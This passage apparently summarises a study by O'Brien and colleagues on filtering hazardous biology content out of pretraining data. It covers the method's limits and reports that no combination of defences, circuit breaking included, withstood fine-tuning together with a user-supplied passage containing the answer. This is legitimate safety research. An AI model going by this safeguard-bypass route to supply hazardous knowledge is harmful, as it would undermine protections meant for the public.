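Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot repair an existing model, and addressing a danger that developers recognise later would require another training run. Narrowing the filter's word list to keep more harmless documents also lets more hazardous ones through. A filtered model can still use hazardous material that a user supplies. Circuit breaking interfered with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the model's ability to use supplied material when users can reach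 it only through a company's servers, because the company could let trusted researchers connect the model to a database of sensitive biology and withhold the database from everyone else.
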